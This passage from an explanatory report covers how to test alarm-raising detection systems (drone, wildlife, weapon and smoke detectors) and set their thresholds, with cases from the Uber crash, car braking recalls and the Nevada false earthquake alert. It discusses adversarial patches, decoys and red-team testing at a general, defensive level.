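*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested a drone detector on videos with ten levels of artificial fog. Between clear air and the thickest fog, the detector's mean average precision fell by 96%, mostly because it failed to detect the drones. Most of the loss came in light to moderate fog, so a test that compared only "clear" with "foggy" would not have shown how early the detector failed.

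Adding foggy pictures to the training data helped at every fog level but lowered the clear-sky score by 9.1%, and the detector still failed in the thickest fog. The artificial fog was densest at the centre of the picture, where most of the drones were, so these results cannot be converted into a visibility in metres.

Wildlife cameras closely resemble fixed alarm cameras, and some send alerts to rangers. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested four models on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of them from the projects that supplied the African training data. One model identified the species correctly in 90% of the pictures. The other three were correct in 53% to 56%, although two of them were trained on the same regional data as the best model. Those two detected no animal in about a quarter of the pictures.

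The test revealed false alarms caused by confusing one species with another. In 76 pictures, the best model mistook an aardvark for a giant pangolin, a target of poachers, although there were no giant pangolins in the test. The test did not measure false alarms from empty scenes, because every picture showed an animal.

Average accuracy across many locations can hide locations where a model performs very badly. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran one model on pictures from 546 fixed cameras. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 of them and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

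Conditions also changed over time at each camera, as plants grew and animals migrated. Retraining on a camera's own past pictures helped or hurt depending on the method. At 20 of the cameras, the simplest method lowered average accuracy in the following period from 76% to 53%, while a more careful one raised it to 82%. An operator who retrains a system therefore needs to test it again before relying on it.

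### The Air Force target-recognition test

A US Air Force experiment shows how a system can fail under new conditions without warning its users. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official, described it in 2021, and Defense One reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

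The program was also 90% confident in its answers. Simpson was describing the program's own confidence, though some retellings present the 90% as the staff's belief about its accuracy. A user who relied on that figure would have expected 9 in 10 answers to be correct, when only about 1 in 4 were. The program was poorly calibrated, so users could not tell from its stated confidence that its recognition was failing.

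The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so Simpson's account doesn't show which of them reduced accuracy. Simpson also gives no separate figures for misses and false alarms. Simpson blamed the training data. Military developers often have many pictures from one viewpoint and few from any other, and Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, expects developers of nuclear warning systems to fill similar gaps with simulated data.

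Project Maven, the Pentagon's main image-analysis program, also loses accuracy when conditions change. According to Bloomberg figures cited in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article (York, 2024), soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60% of the time, but Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A system can answer "too unfamiliar to judge" as well as "alarm" or "no alarm". It gives each picture a familiarity score and abstains if the score is below a threshold. One simple score is the probability that the classifier assigns to the answer it rates most likely. Other methods measure how far the classifier's internal features for the picture are from those for the training pictures.

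Researchers usually set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar pictures, then measure the share of unfamiliar pictures it also accepts. They call this share the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95. A "positive" here is a picture accepted as familiar, not an alarm.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) identifies 655 of ImageNet's test photographs that show objects belonging to none of its 1,000 categories. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, which the original labellers had marked as an electric ray. Every tested combination of a classifier and a method for detecting unfamiliar objects accepted at least 51% of these pictures as familiar. The test is unusually hard, since each picture had already fooled a person, and leading methods accepted far fewer pictures from an earlier collection. It is still relevant to warning systems, because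 lookalikes that could fool a person are the kind of object that causes false alarms.

Other tests have found similar gaps. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), which uses industrial images, the method with the best average performance accepted 93% of pictures of rye flakes when the familiar class was almonds. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 methods, some of them on a classifier for skin lesions. Most methods detected unexpected marks more easily when the marks were close in colour to the lesions. One common method detected red ink much better than black ink, although black looks less like skin.

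One possible explanation, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), is that many methods measure how uncertain the classifier's answer is, or how unusual the picture's features are, rather than whether the picture comes from a new source. A classifier can give an answer with high confidence even when the object was absent from its training data.

Abstention also creates work. At the usual setting, a system abstains on 5% of familiar pictures. At the school with 50 cameras, where the system makes 72,000 judgements a day, that would mean 3,600 needless abstentions daily. Accepting 99% of familiar pictures would reduce that to 720, but the system would also accept more unfamiliar ones.

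The tester has to count abstentions, since a system that abstains on every difficult scene will look excellent on the rest. The operator also has to decide what happens after an abstention. If the system treats it as "no alarm", anyone who can make a scene look strange can prevent the alarm.

### Hiding an event and provoking a false alarm

An opponent may want the system to miss a real event, such as a theft or an attack, or to report one that is not happening. Someone who provokes false alarms may want to disrupt the site, draw guards away from another entrance, or tire the staff until they ignore the alarm or raise its threshold.

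A person can cover a weapon or change its outline to avoid detection, or make a harmless object resemble a weapon to trigger a false alarm. Researchers also design adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier fail. Some are digital images with changes that people cannot see. Others are printed patterns that a person could wear and that look like abstract art to a guard. Writing in the scene can also influence the answers of multimodal models.

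Decoys mainly provoke false alarms, but they can also help hide real targets. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, and their crews reported destroying about 80. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, quotes the official survey of the air war, which could not confirm any of them. Most or all of the objects hit were apparently decoys, tanker trucks or other things that resembled launchers on the aircraft's sensors. Trained people made these mistakes, so the problem is older than image classifiers. Loss expects opponents to adapt their concealment to AI in the same way and warns that they might also tamper with its training data.

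An attacker can feed the system false sensor data without changing anything in front of the camera. Someone with access to the connection between camera and computer could substitute old footage of an empty corridor, or insert footage of a gun. Even a perfect classifier would be fooled, because the footage it classified would not show the actual scene. Better image recognition cannot fix this, so the site has to secure its cameras and connections and check that the video is live and comes from the right camera.

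### Current robustness measurements

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) measured how well eleven compact models find a person wearing an adversarial patch. They designed a separate patch for each model, using full access to its inner workings. To exclude failures that any covering would cause, they counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size. The table shows five of the models.

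| Model | Type | Failed to locate the person | Reported nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector | 78% | 73% |
| InternVL3-2B | Multimodal | 58% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Multimodal | 20% | 0% |
| YOLO-World | Detector | 18% | 16% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Multimodal | 9% | 1% |

Multimodal models were not safer as a group, since results varied more within each type than between types. The last column matters most for an alarm that only detects whether a person is present, because a box in the wrong place would still set it off. Qwen3-VL-2B always drew a box, but the test contained no empty scenes, where a model that always does so would raise a false alarm every time.

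These figures assume an opponent who knows which model a site uses, and one who doesn't will probably do worse. Some of the test pictures showed people in shirts that earlier researchers had designed to fool older detectors, but every model still found at least 95% of the wearers. The figures are not an upper limit on what an opponent could achieve, however, because Liang and colleagues added the patches digitally and tried only one type of attack.

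### What certified defences guarantee

Certified defences provide a mathematical guarantee that no alteration within a stated limit can change the classifier's answer for a particular picture. In one widely used method, randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If a share p of the noisy copies (more than half) receives that answer, it cannot change as long as the total alteration is smaller than

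R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The system estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence and not with certainty.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is about 1.16. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, an alteration of √3, or about 1.73. The guarantee therefore does not cover even one such pixel, let alone a patterned coat, although it does cover a very faint change across the whole picture.

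Other methods can certify that no patch up to a set size will change the system's answer. They typically classify many copies of the picture, each with a different part covered, so that at least some copies contain none of the patch. None of these guarantees covers decoys, disguises or substituted video. A certified answer can also be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable.

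### Why an average error rate does not limit an opponent

An average false-positive rate weights each harmless scene by how often it occurs. Suppose that a particular umbrella, held at a particular angle, always triggers the alarm, but appears that way by chance in only one minute in ten million. It then adds one in ten million to the measured rate, and a test of three million minutes would probably never include it. But a pupil who discovers the trick could use it once on each of 200 school days, which would add 200 false alarms a year to the 26 that the school with 50 cameras has under ordinary conditions.

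Rare pranks can also sharply reduce precision. In the earlier example of a school network, a gun appeared at each school about once in 140 years. If one pupil at each school sets off the alarm on purpose every year, deliberate false alarms outnumber real guns by 140 to 1. Precision would then be below 1% even if the classifier never made an accidental mistake.

Sensitivity has the same weakness. A system may detect 95% of varied staged events, but an attacker who finds one reliable way to hide a gun will use it every time, and the system's sensitivity to that attacker will be close to zero. The relevant figure is the error rate on the worst input an attacker can find and produce, which random sampling does not measure.

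### The test plan

The tester first works with people who know the site to list the conditions to test. For a school, these might include fog, low sun, snow, infrared video at night, a dirty lens, a replacement camera, sports days and plays with costumes. The list should also include faults in how the system handles files. For example, an early version of Fergus's alert system read a slow upload one second after it began, found no animal in the incomplete file and sent no alert.

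Each condition then gets its own false-positive rate and sensitivity. If a condition makes up a share w of all decision units, and the tester wants it to add no more than b to the overall false-positive rate, the rule of three gives the number of independent harmless cases needed without a false alarm:

n ≈ 3w / b.

The shares below are invented, and b is one in a million.

| Condition | Share of minutes | Harmless minutes needed |
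|---|---|---|
| Costumes and stage props | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Fog | 1% | 30,000 |
| Low sun | 3% | 90,000 |
| Infrared at night | 40% | 1.2 million |

The contributions add up, so these four conditions together could still produce four false alarms per million minutes. With many conditions, some of the limits will also be wrong by chance. To be 95% confident that all twenty limits hold, the tester replaces the 3 in the formula with 6. Minutes from the same foggy morning are not independent, so the tester needs minutes from many foggy days.

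Developers must reserve some sites and seasons for testing only. A fixed camera repeatedly photographs the same background, and a classifier can learn to use that background as a clue. Tests on new pictures from familiar cameras therefore substantially overstate accuracy at new locations, as *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) recounts from earlier wildlife research. The tester should report results for each held-out site separately and show the worst result beside the average. If the developers trained on footage from spring and summer, the test should include footage from autumn and winter.

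Finally, an independent team tries to cause both kinds of error by carrying a replica gun past the cameras without setting off an alarm and by triggering alarms with harmless objects. Its members should not work for the vendor or depend on the sale. They need at least as much knowledge of the system as a realistic opponent could get, which may include a copy of the software to practise on. They also need consent from whoever runs the network before trying to feed in false video, and the people who respond to alarms have to know about any live trial.

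The team reports every method it tried, how long each took to find, what it cost and how often it worked when repeated. If the team finds no weakness in 300 attempts, an opponent's chance of success could still be above 1%, because the rule of three assumes random cases and an opponent may think of something the team did not. If the vendor fixes a weakness, the team should retry the original method and try variations on it. The tester should also repeat the false-alarm tests, since the fix may have changed the error rates under ordinary conditions.

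## Setting the alarm threshold

Once a tester has measured the error rates, the operator has to choose the alarm threshold, which is the score at which the system raises an alarm. As the National Physical Laboratory's test of face recognition showed, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real events. Whether to raise it depends on how common the event is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

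### The cost rule

Suppose that a system has just scored a picture, and that p is the probability that the picture shows a real event. If the staff act and nothing is wrong, they pay the cost of a false alarm, F. If they do nothing and the event is real, they pay the cost of a miss, M. Averaged over many such pictures, acting costs (1 − p) × F and doing nothing costs p × M. Acting is cheaper when

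p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the staff should act whenever the probability of a real event is above 1%. The harm of a miss, M, includes only the harm that a prompt response would have prevented. If guards would always arrive too late to make a difference, M is close to zero, however terrible the event.

The rule is also easy to state in odds. The staff should act when the odds of a real event exceed F / M. With F / M as the target odds, the earlier formula for the required likelihood ratio becomes

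(F / M) × ((1 − base rate) / base rate).

If the event becomes ten times rarer, the evidence has to be ten times stronger.

The likelihood ratio at a given score is how much more often real events get that score than harmless scenes do. Dividing sensitivity by the false-positive rate gives the average of this ratio over all scores above the threshold. An operator who looks only at the average may set the threshold too low, because strong alarms can keep the average high even when the weakest ones are not worth acting on.

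### One detector at three thresholds

A hypothetical recycling company uses 190 cameras to look for smoke in piles of waste, where discarded batteries start fires. The software makes one judgement per camera per minute, or about 100 million a year. Ten fires start in a typical year. Only one judgement per fire is useful, because after the first minute the fire is too big for an extinguisher. A false alarm stops the conveyor belts and costs £1,000, while a missed fire does £100,000 of extra damage. Under the cost rule, the company should sound the alarm when the probability of a fire is above about 1%.

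| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | False alarms a year | Missed fires a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | £1,050,000 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1.5 | £250,000 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 4 | £410,000 |
| System off | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 | £1,000,000 |

The middle threshold costs the company the least. Lowering it to 0.5 would catch one more fire a year but add 900 false alarms, so only about 0.1% of the extra alarms would be real. The company would then lose less money by switching the system off. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would save £90,000 in false alarms but cost £250,000 in missed fires.

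The next table keeps the detector and its error rates the same and changes only the number of fires.

| Fires a year | Cost at 0.5 | Cost at 0.7 | Cost at 0.9 | System off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,005,000 | £115,000 | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| 10 | £1,050,000 | £250,000 | £410,000 | £1,000,000 |
| 100 | £1,500,000 | £1,600,000 | £4,010,000 | £10,000,000 |

The best threshold is 0.9 with one fire a year and 0.5 with 100 fires a year. The minimum likelihood ratio falls from 1 million to 10,000. A vendor's default threshold that suits one customer can therefore be badly wrong for another.

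A company that knows its base rate only to within a factor of ten either way could reasonably choose a threshold of 0.7. In all three rows, that threshold costs at most £100,000 a year more than the best one, while each of the others costs at least £955,000 a year more than the best in at least one row.

### Comparing systems at the working threshold

A buyer can compare detectors by their sensitivity at one fixed false-positive rate, as NIST does. If the recycling company can handle 100 false alarms a year, that rate is 1 in a million. Small differences in measured sensitivity mean little, because a detector that finds 85 of 100 independent staged fires has a 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity of about 76% to 91%.

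A buyer who prefers a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity, has to draw it for the site's own base rate because precision depends on that rate. At a sensitivity of 85%, the smoke detector has a precision of 7.8% if the site has ten fires a year and 0.8% if it has one.

Drummond and Holte (2005) argue in *Learning to Live with False Alarms* that precision is most useful in searches where the user needs only a few good results. They mention a particle physics program that succeeded although unwanted events outnumbered wanted ones by a million to one. The program could ignore most of the wanted events, which a fire alarm cannot do.

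They prefer cost curves, which show how much a classifier saves under different base rates and costs. The horizontal axis combines the base rate b with the two costs:

x = b × M / (b × M + (1 − b) × F).

The vertical axis shows the average cost on a scale from 0 to 1:

y = miss rate × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x).

Each threshold is a straight line on this graph, and the best threshold for the conditions at any x is the one with the lowest line there. A system that never raises an alarm has the line y = x, and one that always raises an alarm has the line y = 1 − x. A classifier is worth using only where its line is below both of these.

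With ten fires a year, the recycling company is at x = 0.00001. The detector's cost at a threshold of 0.7 is y = 0.0000025, a quarter of the cost of never raising an alarm. Drummond and Holte would call this a relative cost reduction of 75%. The first table shows the same saving, with the cost falling from £1,000,000 to £250,000.

### When a classifier barely beats a trivial rule

Drummond and Holte calculated how much the best possible classifier could reduce losses from errors compared with the better of the two trivial rules. They assumed that the measurements for events and harmless cases follow two overlapping bell curves. When the two classes were equally important, their strongest classifier reduced losses by 80%. The reduction fell to about 50% at an imbalance of 10 to 1 and about 25% at 50 to 1. Two weaker classifiers, which began with reductions of 20% and 50%, were almost useless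 at 20 to 1.

Real programs did worse. Drummond and Holte tested a standard decision-tree program on three public data sets, and a trivial rule outperformed it on each one at some level of imbalance. For the hepatitis records, this happened at about the mix of cases actually found in the data.

These imbalances take costs into account. At the recycling company, harmless minutes outnumber fires by 10 million to 1, but a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, so the effective imbalance is 100,000 to 1. The hypothetical detector still saves 75% because its scores for fires and harmless scenes overlap far less than the bell curves did. With one fire a year it saves only 50%, and with one every ten years, all three thresholds cost more than leaving the system off.

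The highest-scoring harmless scenes determine how quickly the savings shrink. In the calculations, the savings shrank more when the score distributions had more extreme values than a bell curve. With two overlapping flat distributions, the relative saving did not shrink. A buyer therefore cannot tell just from how rare an event is whether a detector will be worth using, and also needs the detector's measured error rates at high thresholds.

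Drummond and Holte conclude that if an event is rare and not very harmful, it may be best to wait for it to happen. If it is harmful, users have to tolerate many false alarms. Their conclusion assumes that three mistakes do three times as much harm as one. The assumption fails if staff start to ignore the system after repeated false alarms, because each further false alarm then makes a missed event more likely.

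### Automatic braking

A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, so developers of automatic braking try hard to avoid false alarms. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own self-driving software, and a human operator sat at the wheel.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

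The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's developers had programmed it to suppress braking for the first second because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but no alert told the operator when it began. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

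Without the one-second delay, the alert would have come a second earlier, but the car would still not have braked hard. Uber had designed the software to brake hard only if it could prevent a collision within its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, and that limit was already too low to prevent one when the delay began. A rough calculation suggests that steady braking at the limit, from the moment the software recognised the emergency, would have about halved the impact speed.

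The NTSB accepted that a short delay can be reasonable in experimental software, but found that not braking hard when a collision was unavoidable increased the risk. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, mainly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

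Ford restricted the cruise control in BlueCruise, its hands-free driving system, for a similar reason. Above 65 mph, the cruise control ignored vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because the sensors can mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars (NTSB, 2026). In its own inquiry, the US road safety regulator gave the limit as 62 mph (NHTSA, *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise*, 2025). The NTSB investigated two crashes involving BlueCruise in 2024. Both cars were travelling at over 70 mph at night when they hit stationary vehicles, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the separate emergency braking system braked before the impact.

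In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States because their camera software could brake earlier than drivers expected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) lists 376 reports, including four in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries. Hyundai's new software changes when the brakes engage and how close the vehicle ahead has to be, which in effect raises the threshold. The recall report does not estimate how often the new software will brake too late for a real hazard.

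NHTSA took no action over a much larger number of complaints about Tesla. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars, about 40 times as many per vehicle as in the Hyundai recall. With cruise control on, the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although drivers saw nothing ahead. The agency found no crashes and closed the inquiry in June 2026, citing a "low demonstrated hazard". Reports had also dwindled since Tesla updated its software in 2022. NHTSA added that closing the inquiry does not mean there is no defect.

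Complaints are a poor measure of how often false braking occurs, because many drivers never complain and publicity prompts others to complain. The different outcomes are still consistent with the rule that the harm from each false alarm matters as much as the number of false alarms.

### Graded responses

One system can trigger several responses, each with its own threshold. Ford's cars have a lower confidence threshold for sounding a warning than for braking, because a needless warning does less harm than needless braking. In the Philadelphia crash, one of the two, the sensors detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but the confidence was too low for emergency braking. The software requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to react.

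A school with gun detection could respond to a possible gun by logging the picture, having the software look again, alerting staff or calling the police. To set the threshold for each response, the school can decide how many needless responses of that kind it would accept in order to respond to one real gun. If it would accept N, it considers a miss N times as bad as a false alarm, and the cost rule gives a threshold of 1 / (N + 1).

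The values of N below are invented. The last column uses the network of 7,000 school cameras from earlier, where the odds that a given minute of video showed a gun were 1 to 3.7 billion.

| Response | Needless responses accepted per gun | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the picture | 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 37 |
| Analyse more frames | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 3,700 |
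| Show the picture to staff | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 370,000 |
| Lock the doors and call the police | 10 | 1 in 11 | 370 million |

If a staff member spends 30 seconds on each picture, checking 10,000 false alarms takes about 83 hours. Many schools might accept that to find one gun. For a stricter comparison, the school should weigh each response against the next milder one, counting only the extra burden and the extra harm prevented.

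The network's alarms had a likelihood ratio of 1 million, which is high enough to justify showing a picture to staff but far too low to justify calling the police automatically. Before the police are called, evidence from the person who looks at the picture, or from another sensor, would have to raise the ratio by a factor of 370.

Each extra step also takes time. If an attacker starts shooting 10 seconds after drawing a gun, a response that begins after 30 seconds of checking prevents less harm than an immediate one. The school should measure how long the whole sequence takes and reduce M to match. People disagree even more about how much time is available to check a warning of nuclear attack.

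### Harms that are hard to price

A defender of the cost rule can argue that every threshold implies a price for a child's life and for an innocent pupil's confrontation with armed police, even though many people object to setting one. Suppose a gun appears at a school once in 140 years, and the school raises its threshold to avoid 20 false alarms a year, which lowers sensitivity from 95% to 85%. Over 1,400 years, the school would avoid 28,000 false alarms and, on average, miss one more gun. The choice makes sense only if those false alarms would do more harm than the missed gun, even if nobody at the school has done the calculation.

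This reply answers only part of the objection. The people who suffer from false alarms may not be the people the system protects, and adding up the harm to everyone hides an unfair distribution. An average can also hide a small chance of disaster, such as police shooting a pupil who is holding an umbrella.

The school could instead limit how often it will tolerate false alarms and choose the threshold that gives the highest sensitivity within that limit. This resembles the approach that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed for hypothesis testing in the 1930s. With 50 cameras that each make one judgement a minute, a limit of one false lockdown a year means a false-positive rate of about 1 in 26 million. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets this limit takes about three years of operation at the school without a false alarm.

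A school can set a limit on false alarms, such as one false lockdown a year, without estimating the base rate or the harm from a miss, so the limit can work even for events whose frequency nobody knows. Parents, pupils and staff can also debate such a limit more easily than a ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm.

But a fixed limit on false alarms stays the same however great the danger is. If the recycling company allowed only 50 false alarms a year, it would have to choose 0.9 from its three thresholds. That would cost it £160,000 a year more than a threshold of 0.7 if there were ten fires a year, and £2.4 million more if there were 100.

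The operator also needs to set a minimum sensitivity, because a system that never raises an alarm would meet any limit on false alarms. Regulators can set a minimum too. According to the NTSB, a US standard will require automatic braking on most new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting stopped vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph. If no threshold satisfies both the limit on false alarms and the minimum sensitivity, the system is not good enough to trigger the intended response, though it may still be good enough for a milder one.

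## Confirming alarms with a second sensor or a human reviewer

A site can cut false alarms without raising the detector's threshold by requiring a second sensor or a person to confirm each alarm before anyone acts on it. The size of the reduction depends on how often the detector and the second check make the same mistake.

### Two sensors that must agree

Suppose that two sensors each raise one false alarm a year at random times, and that the site acts only when both raise an alarm within ten minutes. Either sensor can go first, so

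false agreements per year = 2 × r₁ × r₂ × w,

where r₁ and r₂ are the sensors' false alarms per year and w is the ten-minute window as a fraction of a year, about 1 in 52,600. With one false alarm a year from each sensor, they agree falsely about once in 26,000 years.

Two sensors at the same site are seldom fully independent. A power surge, a thunderstorm or a faulty software update can set off both at once, which engineers call a common-cause error. The table shows how even a small share of such errors changes the result.

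| Share of each sensor's false alarms with a common cause | Average time between false agreements |
|---|---|
| None | 26,000 years |
| 0.01% | 7,200 years |
| 0.1% | 960 years |
| 1% | 100 years |
| 10% | 10 years |

Shortening the window from ten minutes to one would make chance agreements ten times rarer, but if 1% of false alarms had a shared cause, the sensors would still agree falsely about once a century. Adding a third sensor would help just as little if the same causes set off all three. If the three were independent, they would agree falsely within a ten-minute window about once in 900 million years.

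An operator cannot easily measure a share this small. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1% of one sensor's false alarms coincide with a false alarm from the other takes about 300 false alarms with no such coincidence. At one false alarm a year, that is 300 years of records from one pair. It is more practical to list everything both sensors depend on, such as the power supply, the network, the mounting pole and the weather, then disturb each one and see whether both sensors react.

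Requiring both sensors to agree also lowers sensitivity. If each sensor detects 90% of real events and their misses are independent, both will detect only 81%. Where misses matter more than false alarms, operators can instead act when either sensor raises an alarm. They will then detect 99% of events but get about twice as many false alarms as with one sensor.

The same reasoning applies to two judgements of one person or picture. The gate camera in the first section flagged 90 people with guns and 999 without. Suppose everyone it flagged then goes through a second check, which also has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

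| Share of the camera's false alarms that the second check repeats | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| 5% | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| 50% | 81 | 500 | 14% |

In every row, the second check wrongly flags 1% of all the unarmed people in the crowd, so a buyer who knows only that figure can't tell which row applies. To find out, the tester has to measure the second check's error rate on the cases the first check got wrong.

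### Different vision models make similar mistakes

The cheapest second check is another image classifier that looks at the same picture. To measure how far two classifiers share their mistakes, researchers use error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here, two classifiers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pictures. If they agree on 92% instead, κ is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. When one classifier is wrong, the other is then also wrong 60% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

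For two classifiers with the same low false-positive rate, κ on harmless pictures is almost exactly the share of each classifier's false alarms that the other also raises. A κ of 0.5 would put the gate in the last row of the table above.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced this measure in *Beyond Accuracy*, which compares image classifiers with one another and with people. Classifiers with quite different designs were remarkably consistent in their errors. Consistency between classifiers and people was little above chance, which is encouraging for sites that use a human reviewer.

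Different language models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The questions were not about security cameras, so the 60% figure cannot be applied to gun detection, but the result is a reason to doubt that systems from two vendors provide independent checks.

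A second sensor is usually more useful if it measures something different from the first. A metal detector can rule out a shiny wrapper that looks like a pistol on camera, and a heat sensor can rule out a cloud that looks like smoke. Missile warning networks combine satellites and radar for the same reason.

### The false earthquake alert in Nevada

On 4 December 2025, phones received a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but there was no earthquake. The warning came from ShakeAlert, a network of ground sensors run by the US Geological Survey (USGS). According to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*, the agency thought this was probably its first completely false earthquake report.

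ShakeAlert already requires data from at least four sensors, placed about 20 km apart, because lorries and building work can shake a single one (FOX 5 DC, *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*, 2025). USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) reports that the system had received data from five seismometers when it sent a false alert. The agency's preliminary analysis attributes the alert to a combination of issues.

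Five unrelated accidents are an unlikely explanation. If four seismometers each gave one random false signal a day, all four would do so within the same ten seconds about once in 440 million years. Even with 10,000 such groups, it would happen only about once in 44,000 years. A much more plausible explanation is a fault that affected several sensors, or the software that combined their data, which all the sensors share however far apart they are.

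Staff who are on watch at all hours also examined the data, judged the alert false and removed it from the agency's web pages. By then the message had gone out through the government's emergency alert system, phone operating systems and the MyShake app. An earthquake warning is useful for only a few seconds, so waiting for a person to confirm it would have made it too late to help.

### Two-stage screening

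Many systems run a fast, sensitive check first and a slower, more accurate one after it. The first stage should miss almost nothing, and it can raise many false alarms as long as the second stage can check them all.

*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (Hossen, Mistry and Kamal, 2026) describes a fabric inspection system built for small clothing factories that runs on a computer costing about $100. The first stage is a small neural network trained to compress and redraw pictures of flawless fabric. It redraws holes and oil spots badly, so a large difference between the original and the redrawn picture suggests a defect. The second stage, an object detector, examines only the suspicious pictures and identifies the type of defect.

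The test contained 20 pictures of defective fabric and 229 of good fabric. With its threshold set to avoid misses, the first stage flagged all 20 defects and 113 of the good pictures, so 85% of the 133 pictures it forwarded were false alarms.

The first stage is meant to discard good fabric without losing defects, so that figure alone does not make it a failure. The more serious problem is that it forwarded 53% of all pictures, which left the second stage with more than half of its former work. The complete system ran 36% faster than one that used the detector on every picture, but Hossen and colleagues attribute 91% of that gain to loading new pictures while the computer analysed earlier ones, rather than to screening.

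Defects made up 8% of the test pictures and would be rarer in a well-run factory. If one picture in 1,000 showed a defect, the same first stage would forward 49% of all pictures, and 99.8% of those would be false alarms. Fewer defects would hardly reduce the second stage's work, because false positives cause nearly all of it, so only a lower false-positive rate in the first stage would help.

The second stage cannot recover a defect that the first one discards. If the first stage catches all 20 defects in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 83% to 100%, so the whole system could still be missing one defect in six.

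The two stages also share part of their training. The researchers taught the first network what defects look like by training it to imitate the internal features of a detector of the same type as the second stage's. This may have improved the first stage, but it could also have given both stages some of the same blind spots. A tester should check for shared blind spots in any system where one model has learned from another.

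### Rare targets and human reviewers

A human reviewer is often the last stage before the police or a surgeon acts. The reviewer's base rate, the share of incoming alarms that are real, is the precision of the previous stage. In the hypothetical network of 7,000 school cameras, a reviewer would see about 3,700 false alarms for each real gun.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

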